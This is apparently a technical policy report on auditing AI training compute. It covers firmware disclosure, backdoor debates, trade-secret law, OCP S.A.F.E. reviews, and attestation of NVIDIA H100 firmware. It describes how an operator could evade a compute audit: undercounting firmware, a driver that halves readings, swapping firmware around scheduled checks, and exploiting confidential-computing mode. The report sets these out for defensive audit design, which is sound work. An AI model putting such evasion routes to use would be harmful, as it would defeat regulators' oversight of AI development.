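### Whether disclosure helps attackers

A vendor may also object on security grounds. Even if disclosure gave rivals no advantage, it might help someone break into the chips or falsify their readings.

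The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes a related complaint about the Chip Security Act, arguing that mandatory location verification would create new vulnerabilities in American chips and the systems that depend on them. CSIS reports a similar fear that a chip which "calls home" gives attackers another way in. Both objections concern adding a feature to the chip, whereas disclosing documents adds nothing to it. Any flaw in the firmware is there whether or not an auditor reads the code, but disclosure changes who is likely to find it first.

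Some evidence suggests that openness helps defenders. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues described a hardware security laboratory that does 90% of its test attacks on open-source systems, because they are much easier to study and their makers are more willing to change them. Hardware companies seldom invite such tests, according to the interviews, and NVIDIA had no programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws when the paper appeared. Secrecy has not kept attackers out either. Baker and colleagues cite several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the hardware protections of leading companies. This evidence comes from anecdotes and interviews, but it is consistent with NVIDIA's own August 2025 statement, which recommends "independent validation" as one ingredient of product security.

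The objection carries more weight for code that the vendor can't change. A chip's first instructions are in read-only memory, which is permanent once the chip is made. A vendor can fix a flaw in ordinary firmware with an update, but the only complete cure for a flaw in the read-only code is a new chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Publishing this code without a long confidential review first would be reckless, and even that review could reveal a flaw to the vendor that it can't repair.

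Disclosure is also difficult in compute audits because the operator may be the attacker, and the firmware's interface documentation would help it as much as the auditor. Baker and colleagues suggest making some details of a verification method public, so that many people can test them, and keeping others confidential, so that a cheat can't prepare for every check. For an accelerator, the vendor could sensibly publish the counter definitions and give the list of pause and reset commands only to the auditor. The commands wouldn't stay secret forever, because an operator with thousands of chips has plenty of opportunity to experiment.

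Auditors don't need some of a vendor's secrets, such as its private signing keys, because they can check signatures with the public keys. The 2022 thieves also obtained two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, which criminals used to make malicious Windows programs look as though they came from NVIDIA. That harm came from stolen credentials, not from knowledge of a design.

### Whether mandated access is a backdoor

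NVIDIA wrote its statement under pressure from two governments. CSIS recounts that China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chip could be located or disabled remotely. Meanwhile, some politicians and commentators in Washington wanted controls of that kind. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in August that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

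Reber argues that anyone who finds a hidden way into a chip can use it. A government may intend it for use against smugglers, but a criminal or a hostile state could use it against hospitals, air-traffic systems and others that depend on NVIDIA's hardware. A flaw in the hardware would also be permanent. He rejects the comparison with a phone that its owner can locate or erase remotely, because the owner controls that function and can choose not to use it.

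His historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted. It encrypted communications strongly, but a system that kept copies of the keys let the government decrypt them. Researchers found flaws in it, customers distrusted it, and the government eventually abandoned it. CSIS sees striking parallels with the Chip Security Act, and notes that European and Asian companies won business by promoting the privacy of their alternatives.

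In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found the best-known flaw in the Clipper chip. Investigators were to identify the right key from a data field protected only by a 16-bit checksum. A user could try some 65,000 values until the chip accepted a false one, and then had strong encryption that the government couldn't read. The encryption algorithm was classified at the time. The episode is a good argument both against building in access to private communications and for letting outsiders examine a security mechanism before anyone relies on it.

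The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location checks are nothing like the Clipper chip, because a backdoor gives hidden, undocumented access. The check it has in mind would use signal timing to place a chip within about 50 miles. The chip's owner would run the software openly, and the software could not read the chip's data or slow the chip down. The Action Fund also quotes a clause of the bill against requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

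This reply comes from an advocate and concerns location, but the distinction applies to compute audits as well. Giving an auditor documentation doesn't connect them to any chip. Telemetry does, but it only sends data out, so the auditor can't use it to stop a job or change a setting. A kill switch would have to receive commands. NVIDIA makes much the same distinction between hardware backdoors and open monitoring software that customers use knowingly and voluntarily. By that standard, none of the seven disclosures is a backdoor.

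The two sides still differ over consent. An operator can't opt out of a telemetry report that a regulator demands, even if everybody knows about the report. But Martin reported that NVIDIA itself plans to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some cloud providers. A vendor that requires its customers to accept monitoring can still object when a government requires it, but not on the grounds that monitoring must always be voluntary.

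Some proposals for verifying AI agreements do resemble what NVIDIA fears. Baker and colleagues discuss "compliance-locked" chips, which would slow down or stop working unless they regularly received confirmation that their owner was following the rules. For a data centre, this would amount to a kill switch. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could abuse it, and they mention a safeguard that would require several parties to approve any enforcement. They also describe a milder version in which a known set of the operator's own chips would issue the permissions. The auditor would monitor the traffic to and from those chips, so it would learn of every permission but could not block any.

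Shavit's snapshots of model weights fall somewhere in between. They don't let anyone switch off a chip, but they copy the most valuable data off it, and a customer could fairly ask who else might read the copy. An auditor who wants a vendor's cooperation should say explicitly that the request includes neither remote control nor the contents of customers' work. Vendors have some reason to ask for this in writing, because CSIS describes a second phase of the Chip Security Act in which the government would study stronger mechanisms, including reduced performance, and could make them mandatory within two years.

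### What the law protects

Under US law (18 U.S.C. § 1839), information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive has nearly the same test. Both laws allow people to learn a secret by studying a product they lawfully possess. In the EU, though, a valid contract can forbid this, and American vendors often try to forbid it in their licences.

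Under this test, advertised peak rates and the fingerprints of public files aren't trade secrets. Source code and design files almost certainly are, and an unpublished counter definition might be. A vendor that shows a trade secret to an auditor normally keeps its protection if the auditor first signs a confidentiality agreement, which is a standard way of taking reasonable measures to keep information secret.

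Trade-secret status also doesn't entitle a company to withhold information from the state. The EU directive expressly leaves in place any law that requires companies to reveal trade secrets to public authorities in the public interest. In the United States, an agency generally needs a statute, a contract or a court order to compel disclosure. Two laws then limit what the agency can do with the material.

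The first is the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18. A federal official who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority must be removed from the job and can go to prison for up to a year. The Act is aimed at federal officials and employees, so it would do little to restrain a private audit firm or a foreign inspector. Against them, the vendor would have to rely on its contract and on ordinary trade-secret lawsuits. The Act also permits any disclosure that another law authorises.

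The second is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public request government records. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Vendors should therefore get that assurance before they disclose anything. The exemption allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. Any prohibition on release usually comes from the Trade Secrets Act.

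A vendor might also claim compensation under the US Constitution, which doesn't let the government take private property for public use without paying for it. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to register its pesticides, and it objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it in assessing competitors' products. The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether the government owed anything depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

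- Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company had marked as a trade secret. If the agency broke that promise, it could be taking property, and Monsanto could claim payment.
- From 1978 the law told applicants how the agency might use and disclose their data. A company that applied anyway had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell, so it could claim nothing.

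In either case Monsanto's remedy was to seek money afterwards, and the Court wouldn't block the programme in advance. A legislature that wanted vendors to disclose firmware would therefore be wise to state from the start who may see it and for what purpose. It still couldn't be certain of the outcome. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court read the Monsanto decision narrowly, as a case about the sale of hazardous substances, and NVIDIA would surely argue that this reading excludes chips such as the H100.

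Publication seems riskier for a government than confidential review. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made cigarette companies submit the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. An audit law that kept the firmware from rivals and the public would take much less from the vendor, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on such a law.

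Trade agreements also restrict demands for source code. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, selling or using software owned by a company from one of the other two, or products that contain it. Canada, for example, couldn't require NVIDIA to submit its firmware source code before selling GPUs there. The article doesn't restrict what the United States may require of its own companies. It covers source code and the algorithms expressed in it, so counter definitions appear to fall outside it.

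The article makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to make source code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A request connected with the audit of a particular operator would fit this exception fairly well, though a private auditor would need a regulator to make the request. A general rule that every vendor must deposit its code would fit badly.

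The EU's AI Act grants stronger powers, but over the providers of AI models, meaning the companies that develop them and put them on the market, rather than over chip vendors. The European Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model (Article 91) and can evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary (Article 92). Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect the trade secrets they receive, including source code. NVIDIA is the provider of the AI models it releases, but not of the models that other companies train on its chips.

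The provider's documentation has to include the amount of compute used for training, for example in FLOP. If the provider derived that number from NVIDIA's counters, the Commission can ask for the readings and the calculation. But the provider can't hand over a counter definition that NVIDIA never gave it.

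## Having firmware and specifications reviewed in confidence

A vendor that refuses to publish its firmware may still let an outside specialist read it under a confidentiality agreement and publish a short account of the result. Data-centre companies already use this arrangement to look for security flaws. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group whose members develop common designs for data-centre equipment, launched their shared programme, S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), in 2023.

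Before the Open Compute Project (OCP) launched S.A.F.E., only some of a vendor's customers saw the results of a firmware audit, according to Dark Reading's *OCP Launches SAFE to Standardize Firmware Audits*. Each large buyer could therefore make much the same request of the vendor. Under the rules in OCP's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (S.A.F.E., 2023), one reviewer reads the code and every customer can use the result. OCP hopes this will reduce trade-secret objections, which it describes as "competitive objections that prevent source code sharing".

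### How a S.A.F.E. review works

The vendor usually starts the process, though a customer can also request a review. The vendor picks a reviewer from OCP's approved list. An OCP committee decides who gets onto the list, mainly by reading sample reports, and puts newcomers on probation for a year. A company under review may not control its reviewer, and a reviewer may not have ties to a firm that sells software vulnerabilities. The review then goes through these steps:

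1. *Threat model.* This document sets out who might attack the device, by what route and for what. The reviewer checks the vendor's version or writes one. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, a guide from the security firm NCC Group, list what the vendor hands over at this point, including internal design documents, interface definitions and circuit diagrams. The vendor also makes its engineers available for questions.
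2. *Choice of scope.* Scope 1 covers flaws in the code that would let someone compromise the device. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between its components, including any trusted execution environment. Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as disturbing the voltage. One chip can have a Scope 3 review for its root of trust and a lighter one for the rest.
3. *Reading the source.* Specialists read the code, mostly by hand, including the permanent code in read-only memory. They look for ways around the signature check, keys left in the code, forgotten debugging functions and memory errors. They also describe sensitive functions such as remote control, diagnostics and logging.
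4. *Hands-on testing.* In a Scope 3 review, the reviewer may attack a real device. Kondziela and colleagues describe one such job, in which the team soon showed that an attacker could plausibly get past the device's firmware checks by inducing electrical faults.
5. *Full report and repairs.* The vendor receives a confidential report with every finding and how to reproduce it. It fixes what it can, and the reviewer tests the fixes.
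6. *Short-form report.* This is the brief signed public result. It identifies the vendor, the device and the firmware version, with the firmware's hash, and gives the scope of the review. It also lists vulnerabilities with a severity score and a sentence or two on each.
7. *Re-review.* For a new release, the vendor shows the reviewer what has changed since the last reviewed version. OCP expects every production version to go through this.

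The vendor chooses the reviewer and commissions the work, so a reviewer that wants repeat business has a reason not to upset the vendor. OCP can withdraw a reviewer's approval, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it. The vendor also decides whether the short-form report is published, and may hold back unfixed flaws for a time, typically up to 90 days. A reviewer can refuse to issue the report if the vendor withheld too much information. An auditor who finds no report for a product therefore can't tell whether nobody reviewed it, the review went badly or the vendor kept the result private.

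It is also easy to read too much into a published report. Kondziela and colleagues stress that no device passes or fails a S.A.F.E. review, and a report may list serious open flaws. Yet the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* promises vendors a logo and a listing as an "approved product" once the reviewer has submitted its report. An auditor should ignore the logo and read the report's scope and list of flaws.

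*Vendor Security Assessment*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for buyers of network equipment, advises them to disregard audits whose evidence is not widely available and testable. A short-form report doesn't meet that standard, because the evidence is in the confidential report. However, the standard would rule out almost any confidential review, and for firmware source code the realistic alternative is often no review.

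### Which accelerator firmware has been reviewed

The earliest example is AMD's MI300X, a data-centre accelerator that competes with the H100. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes AMD as one of the first companies to "prototype" publishing a short-form audit, for this product line. The post doesn't give the reviewer's name, the scope, the findings or who paid for the review, though under the programme's usual terms AMD would have paid.

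The later history of the MI300X shows how quickly a review goes out of date. In *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025), the server maker Supermicro warned of three vulnerabilities in the accelerator's Satellite Management Controller, one of high severity, which could interrupt service or corrupt data. It is unclear whether the 2023 audit covered that controller. In its May 2026 firmware notes for the MI300X, AMD (2026) lists a fix for a false temperature report after a power loss or reset. AMD handled this as an ordinary bug, but temperature is telemetry, so such errors matter to a compute auditor.

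Other published reports cover equipment around the accelerator. SK hynix published one for a storage drive. AMI, which writes server firmware, published two in 2024, one on the code that starts a server and one on the code for managing it remotely. The security firm Tetrel later reviewed another version of the remote-management code, according to AMI's *MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Compliance* (2025). These reports matter to an audit because the readings pass through the server, but none of them covers the code that reads an accelerator's counters.

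When the Open Compute Project (OCP) launched the programme, it named AMD, SK hynix and Intel as participating vendors, but not NVIDIA. NVIDIA may have joined since, so an auditor of the 10,000 H100s should search OCP's public repository for the exact product and firmware version. Any report there won't include the fee, because OCP lets the vendor and reviewer keep their contract private.

### What a compute audit would have to add

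Like a security reviewer, a compute auditor has to know whether an attacker can compromise the firmware, but the auditor also has to know whether uncompromised firmware counts and reports correctly.

Suppose the firmware on the 10,000 H100s stopped counting tensor activity whenever a chip slowed down to avoid overheating, and 30% of the work was done while chips were slowed. A 40-day training run at 40% utilisation would do about $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, but the counters would record $9.7 \times 10^{24}$, just under the threshold. The fault wouldn't help anyone break into the chip, so a competent security reviewer could notice it and reasonably leave it out of the report.

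OCP's newer minimum requirements, called S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), don't close this gap. *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* (Semiconductor Engineering) explains that they give vendors the concrete targets that S.A.F.E. left out. *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) lists them, including a S.A.F.E. review with a published short-form report. The list mentions performance counters once, to require that vendors provide a way to stop the counters from leaking data between users, and no item requires a counter to be accurate.

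Security and auditing can conflict. NVIDIA switches off the H100's performance counters in confidential-computing mode because they could reveal information about a customer's work. A security reviewer would approve of this, but it would deprive the compute auditor of its best source of data.

Still, an auditor probably doesn't need a separate programme. Vendor and reviewer negotiate the scope of each S.A.F.E. review, and Atredis Partners, one of the approved reviewers, already offers "Auditing and Telemetry" as a review area. The auditor would have to get these questions into the scope:

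- Does each counter count what its published definition says? The reviewer would follow a reading from the hardware register to the point where it leaves the chip, and check every division, rounding and upper limit on the way.
- Under what conditions does a counter stop, reset or overflow? The answer should cover power-saving states, overheating, driver reloads, partitioned chips and confidential computing.
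- Who can pause or reset a counter, and does the firmware keep a record when someone does?
- Can the auditor tell a missing reading from a reading of zero?
- Does the firmware ever behave differently under test? Volkswagen's engine software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted, as American regulators revealed in 2015.
- Where could someone change a reading after the firmware has produced it? Unless the firmware signs its readings, software on the operator's own computers can alter them.
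- Which settings affect the counters, and does the chip's attestation include them? Hummel's list already requires the attested fingerprints to cover any configuration that affects security.
- Did the vendor build the firmware it ships from the code that the reviewer read?

The threat model would also have to change, because an ordinary security review protects the operator, while a compute audit has to treat the operator as a possible attacker.

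The auditor doesn't take part in negotiating the review's scope, although a regulator could tell an operator to request a review that includes these questions. The reviewers are security specialists, but many of the questions call for someone who knows how accelerators perform. Even a perfect reading of the firmware wouldn't catch a circuit that miscounts, so the reviewer would have to run known workloads and compare the reported totals with the expected ones.

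### Other ways to let outsiders see the code

Four other arrangements differ from S.A.F.E. in who reads the code and in how they tend to fail.

| Arrangement | Who reads the source code | What everyone else gets | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.A.F.E. review | A reviewer chosen by the vendor | A short-form report | The vendor holds back the report, or updates the firmware |
| Reading room | Visitors or resident evaluators | A general verdict, if anything | The code in the room isn't the code in the product |
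| Escrow | Nobody, until an agreed event | A contractual promise | The deposit is incomplete or out of date |
| Government laboratory | Officials, or laboratories they accredit | A certificate | The scope is narrow, or an insider abuses the access |
| Open source | Anyone | The code | The parts that matter aren't open |

#### Reading rooms

The best-documented **reading room** is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, which opened in 2010. Huawei owned and funded it. The staff held British security clearances and examined the source code of Huawei's telecoms equipment. From 2014, an oversight board chaired by a senior British intelligence official reported on their work.

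The evaluators could read Huawei's source code, but they struggled to show that it was the code in use. They tried to rebuild the shipped binaries from it. The board's 2018 report describes a pilot with four products. After much effort on both sides, the evaluators could reliably reproduce the released version of only one, and no British network was using that version yet. In 2019 the board still wasn't confident that the code in Banbury was precisely the code behind the binaries in British networks. It also found serious faults in how Huawei built its software. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state.

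An auditor should therefore ask for a successful rebuild before paying anyone to read the code. Some companies already allow rebuilds. Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, lets visitors to its reading rooms compile its software and compare the result with the public version.

#### Escrow

Under **escrow**, the vendor deposits its source code with a neutral company, which releases it only after an agreed event. Business customers use escrow in case a software supplier goes bankrupt. In a compute audit, the event could be a regulator's finding that an operator's readings are inconsistent.

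In most years nobody would read the code held in escrow, so escrow exposes the vendor to less risk than a review, but the auditor would learn nothing from it in those years. A deposit can lack a necessary tool or be several versions old without anyone noticing. The escrow company can prevent this by building each deposit and comparing the result with the released firmware.

With that check, escrow could be useful for audits that look back over a year. The operator may have run six firmware versions in that time, and an auditor who has doubts in December about what ran in March needs the March code. If the vendor had already deposited that version, it couldn't secretly replace it with a cleaned-up one.

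#### Government laboratories

For accelerators, the nearest existing equivalent to a **government laboratory** is FIPS 140-3, a scheme in which the American and Canadian governments certify cryptographic products after accredited private laboratories have tested them. Corsec, which helped NVIDIA through the process, reports in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the H100 completed it at Level 2, the second-lowest of four levels. So NVIDIA accepts outside testing when its customers need it. But the scheme covers encryption and key protection, so the certificate is not evidence that the counters are accurate.

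Nevada's casino regulator comes closer to what a compute audit needs. Its own laboratory examines the code of slot machines, and its inspectors check that the machines in casinos run the approved version. But in the 1990s one of its technicians, Ronald Harris, used his knowledge of the code to rig machines to pay out after a particular sequence of coins. A government laboratory has to watch its own staff as carefully as the vendor's, and even then foreign customers may not trust it.

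#### Open-source components

**Open-source components** remove the need for confidentiality. The leading example is Caliptra, a root of trust that chip designers can build into their own processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA defined it together, according to the Open Compute Project's *Cloud Security Integrating Trust Into Every Chip*. Slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025), which hosts the project, list the same four companies as members of its technical committee.

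Microsoft hired NCC Group to examine an early version of Caliptra in August and September 2023, under S.A.F.E. rules. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers all three layers of Caliptra's code, from the permanent start-up code to the services it provides to the rest of the chip. The reviewers found 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team fixed before publication. Because the code and the full report are public, outsiders can check the reviewers' work, as the NCSC's guidance requires.

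One of Microsoft's test goals was to ensure that nobody could silently drop a "measurement", which here means a firmware fingerprint. A compute audit needs the same guarantee for its counters. Caliptra helps show which firmware a chip has loaded, but it doesn't count operations itself.

Open code also doesn't prove that a given chip contains an unaltered copy. Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* describes a separate audit for vendors that want to use the Caliptra name on a product. Much of what surrounds the root of trust is still closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* had to reconstruct how confidential computing works on NVIDIA's GPUs, and calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

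### A worked case

Suppose a vendor agrees to a review of the telemetry code in version 5 of its accelerator firmware. The vendor chooses an approved reviewer, and the scope of the review includes the auditor's questions.

The reviewer works at the vendor's offices on a computer with no internet connection. While reading the code that collects the counters, the reviewer finds that the tensor counter pauses for a few microseconds whenever the clock speed changes, which hardly affects a monthly total. The reviewer also finds an undocumented command that freezes all the counters and leaves no trace. The vendor keeps the command because its engineers need it, but changes the firmware to record every use. The fix goes into version 5.1, and the reviewer checks it.

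The reviewer then rebuilds the firmware by compiling the complete source code for version 5.1 on a clean machine, and computes the hash of the result. At first it doesn't match the hash of the vendor's release. This is common and usually not a sign of tampering, because compilers often write the time and folder names into their output, and a single different bit changes the whole hash. The vendor fixes these details and releases the firmware again.

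The reviewer still can't reproduce the vendor's digital signature without the vendor's private key, but it can copy the signature from the released file onto its own build and check that the two files are identical. It should also bring its own copy of the compiler, because a doctored compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984.

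A matching hash proves less if the vendor shows the reviewer only the telemetry code and supplies the other parts already compiled. The hash covers the whole file, but the reviewer has read only a fraction of it, and the unread code could overwrite the counts. The reviewer should either search all the source code for anything that writes to the counts or say publicly that it didn't.

Last, the reviewer tests the counters with work of known size. Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 rows and columns takes about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP, and a million repetitions would take a chip like the H100 roughly half an hour. The reviewer calculates the total FLOP from the counters, compares it with the known total, and repeats the test in other number formats and with the chip running hot. In this example, the totals agree to within 2%.

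The vendor then allows the reviewer to publish a short-form report and, because that format is designed for vulnerabilities, a separate signed statement about the counters. The information ends up with different people:

| | Public | Auditor, in confidence | Vendor and reviewer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Product, firmware version and fingerprint | The same | Source code and build tools |
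| Accuracy | Within 2% in the listed formats and conditions | Every test result | How the firmware produces the readings |
| Interruptions | That a freeze command exists and leaves a record | The command, and how to read the record | The code behind it |
| Security | Open vulnerabilities, with severity scores | The same | How to reproduce each flaw |

Anyone can now download version 5.1, compute its hash and confirm that it is the file the reviewer built. They can't confirm that the reviewer read the code carefully, though a second reviewer hired by someone other than the vendor would give them more reason to believe it. The published hash also doesn't show what any particular accelerator is running. Checking that requires a signed report from the chip itself.

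The statement applies only to version 5.1. If the vendor repairs a security flaw the following month, the new version will have a different fingerprint, and nobody will have vouched for its counters. The operator would then have to choose between firmware with a known security flaw and firmware that hasn't been reviewed. It should install the repair, and the audit rules should allow for this, for instance by accepting the new version provisionally for 60 days while the reviewer checks the changes. If the reviewer then found a fault in the counters, the auditor would have to correct or discard the readings from those 60 days.

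## Checking that the reviewed firmware is the firmware running

The hash in a short-form report identifies one firmware file. To check whether 10,000 H100s are running that file, an auditor relies on attestation (each chip's signed report of its firmware and settings) and *secure boot*, which prevents a chip from starting firmware without a valid vendor signature.

The auditor needs both secure boot and attestation. NVIDIA signs every version it releases, so with secure boot alone an operator could run a version that nobody has reviewed, or perhaps an old one with a known flaw. Attestation reveals which version is running, but it depends on secure boot, because an attacker who could start any firmware could write firmware that always reports the approved hash.

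### From a key in the chip to a pass or fail

On an H100 the process runs roughly as follows, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which drew on experiments with the chip, the open parts of NVIDIA's software, and its patents:

1. *Key.* The factory burns a secret key, different for every chip, into fuses that nobody can change afterwards. NVIDIA issues a certificate that vouches for the key.
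2. *Secure boot.* Beginning with the Foundation Security Processor, each stage of the start-up checks NVIDIA's signature on the next. On some boards, a separate controller made by Microchip also checks the security processor's own firmware.
3. *Measurement.* The chip computes hashes of what it has loaded and how it is set up. According to NVIDIA, these cover fixed hardware settings, the start-up firmware stored on the board, the firmware that the driver loads, and the chip's state at start-up and while running.
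4. *Challenge.* The checking software sends a random number, which the chip includes in its report. An operator therefore can't send in an old report again.
5. *Signature.* The chip derives a signing key by mixing its factory secret with measurements of some of its firmware, so altered firmware would lead to a different key. It signs the report with this key. An H100's report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component.
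6. *Certificates.* The checking software follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because the other copy comes from the driver, which an operator could have altered.
7. *Comparison.* The software downloads NVIDIA's signed reference measurements for the versions named in the report and compares them with the chip's records. A mismatch means that the GPU isn't in the expected state.

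NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service runs the checks on the company's own servers and, according to NVIDIA, returns a signed result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the result's contents, including an overall true or false value and separate results for individual checks, such as whether the driver's reference file has the right format. An auditor should also keep the chip's original report, because nobody can repeat the checks later with only a result of "true".

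### What a pass proves

If nobody has extracted the device's keys, a pass proves that a genuine NVIDIA device reported a configuration matching NVIDIA's expected values at the time of the check.

It doesn't prove that the firmware counts correctly. Firmware with a faulty counter would pass every time, provided NVIDIA had released it that way.

A pass also does not cover the software on the host computer. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer reported that the check still passed after they loaded a modified version of the driver's kernel module. The reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its own fuses and firmware, including the firmware that the driver loads, but that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

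The auditor receives the chips' readings through the driver. An operator could install a driver that halves every reading, and all 10,000 chips would still pass the firmware check.

The usual remedy is to attest the host as well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines the GPU's report with one from an Intel processor. The Intel report covers the software in a protected virtual machine, which can include the driver. An auditor who checked both reports would know that the driver was unmodified when the machine started.

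This remedy has a problem on the H100 because the process that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs is part of starting the chip's confidential-computing mode, in which NVIDIA switches off the performance counters. An operator could restart a chip in that mode, pass the check, and then restart it in ordinary mode to do its work. The attestation report would then describe a state in which the counters recorded nothing. The fleet-monitoring service that packages these checks doesn't solve this, since NVIDIA supports attestation there only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. An auditor of H100s should ask NVIDIA whether the chip can attest in ordinary mode. If it can't, a pass is good evidence of which chip the operator has, but weak evidence about the firmware that produced the telemetry.

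A pass is also weak evidence of what happened inside the chip after start-up. Most of the hashes are of files as the chip loaded them, so they might not change if someone took control of the running firmware through a security flaw. NVIDIA's list does include "dynamic" states, but the auditor would need to know which ones.

Finally, the auditor has to connect the result to the firmware review. The reviewer published the hash of a file, but the chip reports hashes of components, so the two need not match. The developer on the forum asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, but got no answer to that question.

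One way around this is to install the reviewed release on a test chip that the auditor controls, request a report and keep the hashes. If the operator's chips are the same model, use the same settings and return reports with the same firmware hashes, those chips have loaded the same firmware.

### Who holds the reference measurements

An auditor who uses NVIDIA's verification service relies on NVIDIA at every step. NVIDIA generates the reference measurements when it builds each driver and each version of the start-up firmware, then signs and hosts the files. It also certifies the chips' keys, reports which certificates are still valid and gives the verdict through its service.

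This arrangement mostly helps when auditing an operator. NVIDIA points out that keeping the reference files outside the customer's systems protects them if those systems are compromised, and the same separation stops a dishonest operator from editing them. But it does not protect against the vendor. If NVIDIA gave a favoured operator special firmware that undercounts, together with a matching reference file, the firmware would pass the auditor's check.

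An auditor can reduce this dependence in three ways.

| | Who compares | Who supplies the expected values | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's service | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | The verdict, the values and the chip's keys |
| Auditor-run checker | The auditor | NVIDIA | The values and the chip's keys |
| Published measurements | Anyone | NVIDIA, in public | That the values belong to the reviewed code, and the chip's keys |
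| Joint measurements | The auditor | The auditor and the operator | The machine that produced the values, and the chip's keys |

**An auditor-run checker** is already possible. NVIDIA distributes a program that compares the firmware's measurements with the reference measurements locally, although it discourages standalone use in production and recommends its software development kit instead. An auditor who runs the program sees every record and knows that nobody altered the verdict. But NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the program still fetches the reference measurements and the certificate status from NVIDIA's servers.

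NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps copies of that data on the premises for sites without an internet connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. An audit firm may need NVIDIA's permission even if it doesn't use Trust Outpost, because NVIDIA's *API Documentation* requires anyone who offers the company's attestation software as part of a paid service to have a commercial licence.

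Using another company's attestation service still leaves the GPU check dependent on NVIDIA. Intel runs its own attestation service for its processors, but its published design sends the GPU check to NVIDIA's service, which uses NVIDIA's reference measurements.

**Published measurements** make it harder for a vendor to treat one operator differently. According to a wiki page from the IETF, which sets internet standards, NVIDIA's public server lists reference files for GPU drivers, start-up firmware, network cards and switches. Anyone can query it, though the download instructions in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* use a key from a developer account. If several auditors regularly save copies and compare them, NVIDIA can't quietly change a file or show one auditor a different version. The auditors still can't tell from a published hash whether it belongs to the code the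 reviewer read.

The reviewer could supply that link. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model*, an industry standard for these files, requires each file to identify its issuer and allows companies in the supply chain other than the manufacturer to supply values. A reviewer that had rebuilt the firmware could perhaps issue its own reference file, and the auditor could require the operator's chips to match both that file and the manufacturer's.

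**Joint measurements** are for parties who don't trust the vendor's values at all. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor and the operator could simulate a compliant start-up together, on a machine that keeps each side's information private, and use the resulting hashes instead. The auditor wouldn't have to see the operator's code, but both sides would need the firmware and an exact description of how the chip measures it, much of which is undocumented. They would also need an independent reason to trust the machine, because checking NVIDIA's measurements inside an NVIDIA chip's protected environment would be circular.

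A national regulator that trusts NVIDIA would do well to run its own checker, save the published files and keep one test chip. These steps cost little and guard against most of what an operator could do alone. Joint measurements make sense mainly between rival states, and even then NVIDIA still controls the chips' keys.

### Showing that the firmware stayed in place

Passing a check on the first of the month doesn't show what firmware the chip ran on the twentieth. NVIDIA's monitoring service runs its checks daily or on demand, but an operator that knew the time of the daily check could restart its chips with the approved firmware a few minutes beforehand and switch back afterwards.

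Random timing prevents this. If a chip spends a share $\varphi$ of its time on other firmware and the auditor makes $n$ checks at independent random moments, the chance of catching it at least once is

$$1-(1-\varphi)^n$$

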